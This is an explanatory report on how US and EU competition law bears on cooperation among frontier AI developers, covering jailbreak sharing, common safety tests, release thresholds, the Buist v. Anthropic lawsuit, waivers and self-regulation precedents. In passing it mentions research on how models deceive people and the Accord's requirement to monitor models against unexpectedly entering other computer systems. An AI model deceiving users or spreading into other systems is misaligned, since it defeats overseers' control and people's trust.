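1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harmed competition.
2. The companies show that it also helped competition, for example by making a product better.
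3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have had the same benefit.

The law firm Holland & Knight thinks the choice between these tests would decide a case about pacing. If a court condemns an agreement outright, the companies can't argue that it did some good. But the law professor Michael Carrier found that plaintiffs failed at the first step in 215 of the 222 rule-of-reason cases decided between 1999 and 2009.

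The Justice Department can prosecute executives who fix prices or limit output, and those convicted can go to prison for up to ten years. Customers can sue for three times what they lost, and a single company may have to pay its rivals' share as well as its own.

### Article 101 in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. If the object is restrictive, the European Commission doesn't have to prove any effect. The article's examples include agreements that limit "technical development", a description that fits a joint slowdown fairly well.

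But Article 101 explicitly allows an agreement that improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it needs to and leaves substantial competition. The Commission can fine a company that breaks Article 101 up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $40 billion for Google's parent company.

No court has ruled on a safety agreement among AI developers, so the table gives only likely answers.

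| Agreement | United States | European Union | What would add to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling rivals about a security flaw | Almost certainly legal | Almost certainly legal | Including prices or launch plans |
| Using a common safety test | Usually legal | Usually legal if open and voluntary | Choosing a test that a competitor is bound to fail |
| Releasing no model that fails a safety threshold | Probably judged by its effects | May need the written exception | Limiting performance instead of danger |
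| Slowing development together | Serious risk of an outright ban | Probably a restriction by object | Agreeing without any legal authority |

### Sharing a security flaw

If OpenAI discovers a jailbreak that works on most chatbots and sends it to Google, Google can block it and the two companies still compete as before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, announced that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, the agencies meant technical details such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output, costs or strategic plans.

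The Justice Department had approved an exchange of this kind among energy companies in 2000. In 2015 Congress exempted sharing information about cyber threats from competition law, but it set an expiry date and let the exemption lapse for six weeks in late 2025.

A warning about what an unreleased model can do is harder to classify, because rivals also learn about a competing product from it. A neutral body could pass on the warning without the launch date.

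### Common tests and a packed meeting

Shared tests usually help competition because they let customers compare products that all claim to be safe. But companies could use the testing body against a rival.

The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members were about to vote on approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel wiring pipes, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

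A jury found that the vote had cost a maker of plastic pipes $3.8 million, which the law tripled. The steel companies argued that they were only trying to influence legislation, which competition law allows. In 1988 the Supreme Court rejected this defence because the companies had lobbied inside a private association whose members had money at stake.

If SAFA adopted a test that open-weight models could never pass, an excluded developer could compare SAFA's founders to the steel companies. The founders would have a much better defence if outsiders had votes and SAFA published its evidence that the test measured a real danger.

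Enforcing a standard through distributors also risks an antitrust suit. In 1961 the Supreme Court let a heater maker sue after the American Gas Association refused to approve its burner and gas companies wouldn't supply gas for it. The maker claimed that its competitors had influenced the association's tests. Cloud providers that agreed to sell only certified models could face a similar claim.

In Europe, a standard normally raises no problem if anyone affected can help write it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary and everyone can use it on fair terms. If SAFA punished members for breaking its rules, compliance wouldn't be voluntary. That wouldn't make the rules illegal, but SAFA might have to justify them.

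### Can safety be a defence?

The National Society of Professional Engineers had about 69,000 members in the 1970s, and its code of ethics forbade them to compete on price. A customer had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners, leaving the public with dangerous buildings and bridges.

Without trying to find out whether this was true, the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that companies can't use a defence "based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". An industry can't decide for itself that it should compete less, though Congress can.

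AI companies therefore can't justify a joint slowdown merely by proving that AI is dangerous. One of the unnamed competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the 1978 ruling arguably stops regulators from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

The companies could still argue that a safety rule helps competition. A hospital can't see whether a model will leak its patients' records, so it may be more willing to buy one if every developer has to pass a test for leaks. In 1999 the Supreme Court took seriously a similar argument for dentists' restrictions on each other's advertising, because patients have trouble judging dentists' claims. But the argument is weakest for rules against the worst dangers, because most of the people those rules protect aren't customers.

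A release threshold is easier to defend if it limits danger instead of performance. Suppose developers agree to release no model that outside testers can get to design a nerve agent. Each can still improve its models as fast as it likes, and the one that builds good safeguards soonest can launch first. If they agreed to release no model that scores above 80% on a programming test until next year, a court could easily see that as a plain agreement to hold back better products.

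In 1999, the European Commission approved an agreement among European washing machine makers to stop making and importing machines below an energy-efficiency threshold. Together, the companies sold more than 95% of the washing machines in Europe. The Commission accepted that customers would have less choice and might pay more, but it estimated that the benefits to society, including less pollution from power stations, were more than seven times the extra purchase cost. An AI threshold would be harder to approve on these grounds, because nobody can estimate the value of avoiding a catastrophe as well as the Commission could estimate electricity costs.

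### Carmakers that held back cleaner technology

In January 1969 the Justice Department accused the American carmakers' association and the four largest manufacturers of conspiring since 1953 to delay pollution controls. The companies had presented their cooperation as a joint effort against smog, and they shared their patents free of charge. But the department alleged they had also agreed not to install new devices before a set date.

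In 1964 the carmakers told California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. The state then approved devices from outside companies, and the carmakers fitted their own to the 1966 models. They settled the case later in 1969, admitting nothing but promising not to restrict each other's work on pollution controls.

The German carmakers BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group held technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust with a liquid called AdBlue. The European Commission found that from 2009 to 2014 they had coordinated the size of the AdBlue tanks and how much liquid the cars would use. Each therefore knew that the others wouldn't try to clean exhaust better than the law required.

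In July 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel. The Commission had never before based a cartel decision only on limits to technical development, so it reduced the fines. It also told the companies that some of their cooperation was legal, such as agreeing on a standard opening for AdBlue tanks.

AI developers who slowed down for safety would have a better motive than these carmakers, whose agreements left the air dirtier. But they too would be agreeing not to outdo each other technically, and their joint safety work could deteriorate in the same way. If developers promised to adopt an expensive new safeguard only when all of them were ready, they would have to wait for the slowest, and a careful developer could no longer embarrass the others by adopting it first.

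### Buist v. Anthropic

Six days after Dario Amodei's call for pacing, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The suit, Buist v. Anthropic, makes a single claim, under section 1 of the Sherman Act (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

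The plaintiffs say the companies agreed publicly when Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that certain safety talks would need a waiver from competition law. The plaintiffs cite that as a sign that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's statement that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption as evidence of intent.

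Companies can form an illegal agreement without a secret meeting. In 1934 the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter addressed to all of them, asking them to make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for certain films. There was no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed the request with each other. The Supreme Court still found a conspiracy in 1939, because each distributor knew the others had received the same request and the distributors had acted on it.

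The distributors changed their contracts after they got the letter. The AI companies have a better defense, because praising an essay isn't the same as slowing down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 four days after the plaintiffs sued, and the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic came at different times. The private talks may be more useful to the plaintiffs, who, Levine reports, point to a working group of company representatives that had allegedly met regularly since July.

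The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost money, even though subscription prices didn't rise. Their theory is a "quality-adjusted overcharge". If a subscriber pays $20 a month for a service that would have been worth $21 with faster competition, the subscriber has lost $1 a month. For 40 million subscribers, an invented number, the loss would be $480 million a year, or $1.44 billion after damages are tripled. The plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement hasn't yet affected the products on sale, because new models take months to develop.

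The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They also accept the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They object to rivals who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", a line from the complaint quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The engineers lost in 1978 on much the same point.

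So far the reported disputes have been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to leave the joint case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By mid-November a judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other companies (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The court had scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

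### How a lawsuit closed the advertisers' alliance

A lawsuit can end a voluntary body long before a judge decides the case. The World Federation of Advertisers started the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019 to help companies keep their adverts away from harmful material online. GARM wrote common definitions of categories such as terrorism and hate speech. It had more than 100 members, but it had no inspectors and imposed no fines, and it said that each member decided for itself where to advertise.

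In July 2024 Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee accused GARM of organising boycotts that probably broke competition law. Musk's social network X sued the federation and several advertisers on 6 August. Two days later the federation closed GARM, saying that the allegations had drained its resources. A federal judge dismissed X's case in March 2026, 19 months after GARM closed.

GARM's members had little reason to pay for a long defence. They could choose where to advertise without GARM, and membership had become a liability, as it had for American banks in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance.

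Frontier developers can afford to defend a lawsuit. If Anthropic put its chance of paying the whole $1.44 billion in the subscriber example at 5%, its expected damages would be $72 million, or about 0.4% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A small testing organisation or a newly founded SAFA couldn't take that risk. SAFA's founders could protect it by paying for its legal defence in advance.

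### What protection companies have now

American companies have less official guidance on working with competitors than they did a few years ago. In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew guidelines from 2000 in which they had said they wouldn't normally challenge a collaboration whose members held 20% or less of the market. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidance, but they don't appear to have issued any by early December.

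A 1984 law, which Congress later widened, partly protects joint research. Courts must judge research ventures by the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the antitrust agencies is liable only for actual damages instead of triple. In the subscriber example, that would mean $480 million instead of $1.44 billion. The law could cover a shared laboratory that studied how models deceive people. It generally doesn't cover an agreement to limit the research that each company does on its own, so it wouldn't protect a joint slowdown.

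In 2004 Congress gave similar protection to standards bodies that are open, balance the interests of those affected and allow appeals. The protection does not cover the companies that take part, so even if SAFA qualified, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still face triple damages for what they agreed at its meetings.

Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. During the pandemic in 2020, the department promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. A letter doesn't stop customers from suing, although a judge may find it persuasive.

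The department can also change its position. In 2015 it issued a letter clearing a new patent policy at IEEE, an engineering standards body, and in 2020 it warned that people were reading too much into the letter.

Informal encouragement from officials provides even less protection. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to keep prices high and said that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that such approval was no defence, because Congress hadn't authorised the scheme. The same would presumably apply if the White House merely encouraged AI companies to slow down together.

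Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might authorise more. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a defence against competition claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. The government used Section 708 in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies. To use it for AI, officials would have to supervise the companies' meetings and argue that restraining AI developers serves national defence.

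### The dispute over a waiver

CBS News reports that Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Mondaq describes current and former enforcers as sceptical about a waiver but open to cooperation on safety.

Legal scholars and campaigners disagree too. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill that would stop competition law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Hanley and Rao oppose a safe harbour, which is a rule that specified conduct won't count as a breach.

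| Who | Position |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wants a narrow waiver for some safety talks |
| OpenAI | Won't wait for an exemption |
| Andrew Ferguson, FTC chairman | Suspects that regulation plus an exemption is "moat-digging" |
| Lina Khan, former FTC chair | Thinks existing laws can deal with dangerous products |
| Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division | Thinks existing law leaves room for safety work and offers to meet developers |
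| Jonathan Kanter, Woodward's predecessor under President Biden | Says legitimate safety work needs no exemption because it is already legal |
| Schnabel and Crane | Want legal protection for work on AI security |
| Hanley and Rao | Oppose a safe harbour |

Almost all of these people accept that developers may warn each other about security flaws and threats. They disagree more about agreements on how fast to develop AI. Kanter thinks AI companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products, whereas Amodei thinks a company that slows down alone will be overtaken.

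Amodei's waiver might also achieve less than he hopes. If it covered only conversations, three companies could legally discuss a six-month delay but not adopt it.

Most of the experts in the Chamber of Commerce's survey opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One expert pointed out that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that harmed competition. The Chamber, a business lobby, doesn't name the experts, so readers can't tell whether any of them advise AI companies.

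Congress came close to granting AI companies a narrow antitrust exemption before the dispute became public. Senators had secured it in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed it. By September Gold wrote that they had "sought" to add it, which suggests that it had been dropped during negotiations. The plaintiffs in Buist could still argue that month that Congress had enacted no exemption.

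### Who gets early access?

A safety measure can also harm competition by leaving companies out. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organisations early access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Early access let these organisations repair their own systems before criminals had anything similar. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and two large security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

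Critics complain that this restricted access shuts out the partners' rivals. A small security company that competes with CrowdStrike couldn't use the model to improve its own product, and its customers might notice the difference. The harm would be greater if partners used Mythos to develop products for sale as well as to repair their own software.

American law gives a company acting alone wide freedom to choose its customers. The legal risk would rise sharply if Anthropic's partners helped decide who else got access to its model. In 1945 the Supreme Court struck down rules of the Associated Press, a news agency owned by newspapers, that let members make it very hard for their local competitors to join. Anthropic could reduce the risk by publishing its conditions for access and letting an independent body hear complaints, although it would still have to refuse companies that couldn't keep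 the model secure.

### Does the law forbid cooperation or deter it?

US competition law probably forbids a simple joint slowdown unless Congress or an existing statute authorises it. The companies can lawfully ask Congress together for a law that slows all of them down, and each can pause alone in the meantime. They have to be careful with conditional promises, though. If Anthropic publicly offered to stop for three months if OpenAI did, and OpenAI accepted, the two would have made an agreement even without signing a contract.

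Competition law deters companies from sharing warnings and running common tests mainly through uncertainty and legal costs. The Frontier Model Forum's members spent about a year working out what they could tell each other, and uncertainty about the law later limited what they shared about copied models. But they still exchanged warnings, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without any exemption. Fear of lawsuits seems to have slowed and narrowed this work but not stopped it.

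Release thresholds are the most uncertain of the four agreements, and the one where legal advice could make the most difference. Holland & Knight point out that a court would treat companies much more favorably if they invested jointly in safety research but set their own timetables. An auditor could follow the same principle by testing every model against a published threshold and telling each developer its own result. The companies would have a stronger legal case if each developer then decided alone whether to release, although this would weaken the agreement.

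A developer that doesn't want to delay a model can also use this uncertainty as an excuse, and outsiders can't easily tell whether competition law is its real reason. One sign would be whether it has asked for guidance. Woodward has promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern, and SAFA's founders could send him a draft threshold and request a review letter before they launch.

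## Government pressure behind private rules

Competition law limits what companies can agree to, but governments can also push them into agreements. A senator who threatens a new law gives an industry a reason to write its own rules first. Few lasting safety schemes have operated without government pressure. The SEC supervises FINRA, the nuclear regulator could close a plant that ignored INPO, and cities required UL's approval in their building codes. Even a scheme with no regulator behind it usually needs courts to enforce its contracts.

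### How the threat of a law works

In 2000 the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett explained why companies might reduce pollution before they are required to. Campaigners have to spend time and money to get a law passed. If companies make part of the improvement voluntarily, a law would add less, and the campaigners may decide that pushing for one is no longer worth the effort.

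Suppose a law would be worth 50 to the public, and getting it passed would cost 30. The public would gain 20 overall, so campaigners go ahead. But if companies voluntarily make an improvement worth 21, the law would add only 29, less than it costs to pass. The campaigners stop, the public has 21 instead of 20, and the companies avoid a law that would have required more than twice as much.

| Cost of getting the law passed | Voluntary improvement needed to prevent it |
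|---|---|
| 10 | Just over 40 |
| 30 | Just over 20 |
| More than 50 | None |

A widely reported accident angers voters and makes a law easier to pass, so companies have to promise stricter private rules to avoid one. When legislators lose interest, a law becomes harder to pass again and companies can go back on their promises.

The threat of a law doesn't stop free riding. Suppose a law would cost each of six companies 100. A joint code would cost each company 20 and cut the chance of the law from 60% to 20%, which saves each company 40 on average. But if every member contributes equally to that reduction, a company that stays out saves 20 and raises the chance of the law by less than seven percentage points, which costs it less than 7 on average. Legislators can change this by threatening the companies that stay out instead of the whole industry.

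Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested their theory on American factories' releases of toxic chemicals around 1990. They used membership of conservation groups to estimate how easily people in each state could organise, and found larger cuts in releases in states with more members. But conservationists can also embarrass a company or boycott its products, so fear of a law may explain only part of the difference.

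In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American factories covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to look for their own violations and report them. Factories were more likely to keep this promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment, or if they had a poor record of obeying the law. Threats can evidently get companies to promise to regulate themselves, but someone still has to check whether they do.

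### Video-game ratings

In December 1993, Senators Joe Lieberman and Herb Kohl held a hearing on violent video games such as *Mortal Kombat*. Two months later, Lieberman introduced a bill to create a federal ratings commission. The senators made clear that the industry could avoid the commission by producing a credible ratings system of its own. The game companies formed a trade association, which opened the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in September 1994.

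A video game publisher fills in a questionnaire for the Entertainment Software Rating Board and sends footage of the game's most extreme scenes. Raters then choose an age category, such as M for players aged 17 and over. The publisher can appeal the rating, or change the game and resubmit it. The board can fine a publisher up to $1 million for hiding content.

The ESRB gets most of its power from other companies. Console makers don't allow unrated games on their machines, and large retailers don't stock them. After players found a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* in 2005, the board changed the rating to adults only, big retailers took the game off their shelves, and its publisher, Take-Two, lost about $25 million on returned copies.

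Ratings by themselves didn't stop children from buying the games, because shop assistants had to refuse the sale. The Federal Trade Commission tested shops by sending in teenagers aged 13 to 16 without a parent.

| FTC report | Teenagers who managed to buy an M-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2006 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2011 | 13% |
| 2013 | 13% |

The labels appeared within a year of the first hearing, but six years later most shops still ignored them. Enforcement improved while the FTC was publishing these results and several states were passing laws against selling violent games to children. By 2013 game shops did better than cinemas, which let in 24% of the teenagers who tried to see R-rated films, and much better than music shops, which sold albums with explicit lyrics to 47%.

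In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's law on violent games because it violated free speech. That removed most of the threat of legislation, yet the 2013 survey result was no worse. Shops had already trained their staff and programmed their tills to ask for identification, so continuing cost them little. Most sales have since moved online, and these surveys don't measure how well age checks work there.

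A rating also limits a company much less than the restraint some AI developers propose. Publishers can still sell violent games to adults, and they don't have to hold a game back for months while a rival's is on sale.

### DNA makers with little to fear

Companies that make DNA to order have maintained a private framework without much government pressure. A customer sends a genetic sequence online and receives the physical DNA by post. Most customers are researchers, but a terrorist could try to order parts of a dangerous virus.

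In 2009 several companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Members compare each DNA order with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins. If an order matches, an expert reviews it and may ask the customer what the DNA is for. Members also check who their customers are and keep records for eight years. Two large companies had first proposed a cheaper, mostly automatic check, but after criticism they accepted one that uses human experts.

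The American government published its own guidance in 2010, with no penalty for ignoring it. In 2024 it planned to require federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen orders. President Trump ordered a revision of that policy in May 2025, days after it was due to take effect. So the consortium has survived for more than fifteen years with only weak and occasional government pressure.

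Screening costs a member much less than it would lose in business if someone used its DNA in an attack. Drug companies and universities also have no reason to object to the checks. As in the stag hunt, a company may prefer to be careful as long as its main competitors are careful too.

The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's capacity. Some other companies also screen orders, but they don't have to, and some compete partly on price. This gap matters because a terrorist needs only one careless seller and can keep looking until he finds one.

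Membership doesn't guarantee effective screening either. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and that 36 of them, including consortium members, sent the DNA. The consortium has survived and attracted members, but it can't protect the public if other companies skip the checks and clever buyers can get past its members' checks.

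Even this framework isn't entirely private. Its members use official lists of dangerous organisms and have to obey export laws. The state provides much of the information they need but hasn't forced them to use it.

### The order that stalled

In May 2026 President Trump called off an executive order on AI hours before he was due to sign it. The draft would have given the government access to powerful models for up to 90 days before release. Companies wouldn't have had to submit their models, and one clause ruled out a compulsory licence (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). David Sacks, until recently Trump's chief AI adviser, had worried that a voluntary review could later become mandatory, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* Technology companies had pressed to cut the 90 days to 14. In June, Trump signed an order for a voluntary review.

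Officials then drafted another order, for a self-regulatory organisation covering the companies with the most advanced models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In mid-August they presented a plan based on FINRA to Trump and to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mark Zuckerberg told Trump in a phone call that he opposed it, according to a White House official cited in Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog*. Another person briefed on the call said Zuckerberg had only asked for appointees who shared Trump's light approach to regulation. Zuckerberg had written that delaying a model's release by even a month would seriously endanger America's lead over China.

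Sacks preferred voluntary ratings like those for films. Infobae's *Zuckerberg llama a Trump preocupado por las nuevas reglas* (2026) reports that he praised the film industry's rules for preventing more intrusive government action. His advice to the AI industry matches the theory of Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the companies would have run either body, so the White House was only debating how much self-regulation it wanted.

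Stan reports that the draft order never won enough support inside the administration. Its failure weakened SAFA, which will have no government supervisor to hear appeals or pressure companies that stay out.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead with SAFA although the threat of federal regulation was weak. In mid-September Trump dismissed calls for stronger guardrails, and Sacks said developers were responsible for making their products safe, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The theory doesn't explain this well, because it assumes companies want to avoid laws. But Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for laws, which would also bind rivals that refuse to join a private agreement. For them, SAFA may be a way to prepare for regulation or to influence it. Meta fits the theory better, since it opposed the supervised body but accepted the less demanding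 Accord.

### The White House Accord

The four-point Accord of 29 September is formally called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, Duball reports. Trump called it morally binding.

The agreement had no deadlines until December. According to CNA, each of the six signatories must now hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, form an internal safety team, and announce how it will monitor its models to keep them from unexpectedly entering other computer systems. Each company will write its own minimum standards for internal controls, but these aren't due until a month after the auditor deadline, so an auditor could start work before there are any standards to check against.

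*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) explains that a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. It is also unclear who decides whether an auditor is qualified. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) calls this kind of gap a giant loophole, though her company sells accredited AI audits and would benefit if the government closed it.

SAFA could fill this gap because it plans to accredit auditors. But it may not open until 2027, after the six companies have chosen their auditors. If SAFA then set strict conditions, some of those auditors might fail them, so the companies would have a reason to argue for easier conditions. The Accord would support SAFA if its signatories agreed now to replace any auditor that SAFA later rejected.

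The Accord could still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and since 1998 it has used that power against firms that broke their own privacy policies. An AI company that falsely claimed to have passed an outside audit could face a similar case, or a suit from its shareholders. It would be hard to sue a company for breaking a promise to have "robust" controls, so company lawyers have a good reason to keep the promises vague.

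### What the laws do to private rules

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI while Congress has debated the subject. The table compares the California and New York laws with the June draft of a federal bill and the European Union's AI Act.

| Law or bill | Main requirement | Largest fine | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January |
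| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| House draft of June | Publish a safety framework and have an auditor check compliance every six months | $1 million per violation per day | Not law |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if higher | Fines possible since August |

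California's law supports private rules by requiring large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they use best practices that the industry agrees on. If SAFA wrote such practices, they could gain some legal weight in California. But a company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's shorter reporting deadline will leave companies with less discretion, since they can't wait for their rivals to agree on what counts as an incident. Developers will probably want one report that satisfies both states, and SAFA's planned reporting rules could help them design it.

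Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the June draft. It applied to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The developers' auditors would have had full access to company records, staff and systems, considerably more access than OpenAI has given its assessors. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have overseen the auditors.

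The draft therefore kept private inspection but added a public body to check the inspectors. The draft's fines were small, though. A violation lasting 90 days could cost a company up to $90 million, or about half a day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter.

The federal AI bill would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Its own auditing rules would have expired at the end of that period. House Democrats rejected the bill within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Blocking state laws could have weakened private rules, because companies would have had less to fear from ignoring them.

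According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the later of the bills she sponsored with Obernolte, and may go ahead without him. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also require audits and disclosure when companies use AI to build better AI. These requirements would cover the internal use of unreleased models, which rivals can hardly observe, and so would make a private agreement on pacing easier to keep.

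The EU has the strongest powers. The European Commission can fine a company 3% of its annual revenue, which would be about $12 billion for Google's parent company. It can also demand information, test a model itself and, in serious cases, order a company to withdraw the model from the European market.

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet the EU's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI accepted only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. Chatham House calls the code a contested, non-binding instrument that is vulnerable to political pressure. But the legal duties behind it are binding, and a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. Meta is therefore still subject to the EU's rules, whereas it could avoid SAFA's rules by refusing to join. The code largely replaces private standards on the subjects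 it covers, though SAFA could still design better tests of whether companies meet it.

### What the elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Some may have been thinking more about their electricity bills than about dangerous models, so Congress can't tell from the poll what law they want.

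Incoming committee leaders have promised investigations into AI companies, including how they disclose safety incidents. An investigation can pressure a company long before Congress passes a law, because the committee can force executives to testify and hand over documents.

A strict federal law is still far from certain. Democrats would need at least four Republican votes in the Senate to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a strict bill, they would need eleven Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House to override him. The new FRONTIER Act could be hard for him to accept, since it leaves stricter state laws in place and he has called for a single national rulebook.

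States may act faster than the federal government. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more states, and Trump can't veto a state law. A company worried about facing several different state laws has a stronger reason to support a federal law or a private standard that states might copy.

The White House and the six companies set the Accord's dates a month after the elections. The timing fits the theory's prediction that companies will offer more as a law becomes more likely, but setting dates may also have just been the next step in carrying out the Accord. If the threat of a law explains the timing, the promises should become stronger once Democrats begin writing bills in January, and weaker if those bills fail.

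### Do private rules delay laws or prepare them?

Some researchers think companies adopt modest rules of their own to avoid stricter laws. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this strategy in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). They described companies' voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials, then asked about tougher regulation. All three groups supported it less if companies had already made a modest effort. The effect was strongest when the whole industry took part.

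These were experiments with hypothetical choices, so they don't show how often voluntary programmes have stopped real bills. The video-game ratings are a clearer example, because Lieberman's bill went no further after the industry created the ESRB. When the Supreme Court struck down California's law in 2011, it cited the ratings as a reason the state had little left to fix. The ratings had helped to prevent a law, but they had also come to do much of what the law was meant to do.

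李 reports a similar complaint about AI from someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum. This person thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating new organisations without solving the problem. The Accord carries that risk because officials can point to it before anyone has completed an audit. Judging by the experiments, SAFA would be a less convincing substitute for a law while Meta stayed outside it.

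The opposite argument is that private rules give legislators methods to copy. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) described the companies' promises as a step towards a legal regime. The companies intended to keep those promises until regulations covered substantially the same subjects. Congress still hasn't passed such regulations, but California has made the companies' safety frameworks compulsory. Similarly, biologists' voluntary rules on joining DNA from different species became conditions for federal funding within about a year of the Asilomar conference.

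DNA screening supports both arguments. The American government adopted a similar procedure in its guidance a year after the companies did, but more than a decade passed before it tried to make researchers use companies that followed that procedure. The consortium may have made officials feel that the problem was already being handled. But without the consortium, they might have had no working procedure to recommend.

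Some opponents of AI regulation evidently believe that private methods can lead to law. Sacks resisted a voluntary review partly because it might become compulsory, but he supported ratings because they might keep the government from intervening. He may be right about both. A review before release would give the government tests, trained examiners and a record of results, which it could use to write a binding rule. A rating shown to customers would give it much less and might still satisfy voters.

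Legislators can make delay less likely by setting a deadline for private rules. Lieberman told the game industry what would happen if it failed to act, and he had a bill ready. The White House told the AI companies to agree among themselves before it would get involved, but it doesn't appear to have said what it would do if they couldn't.
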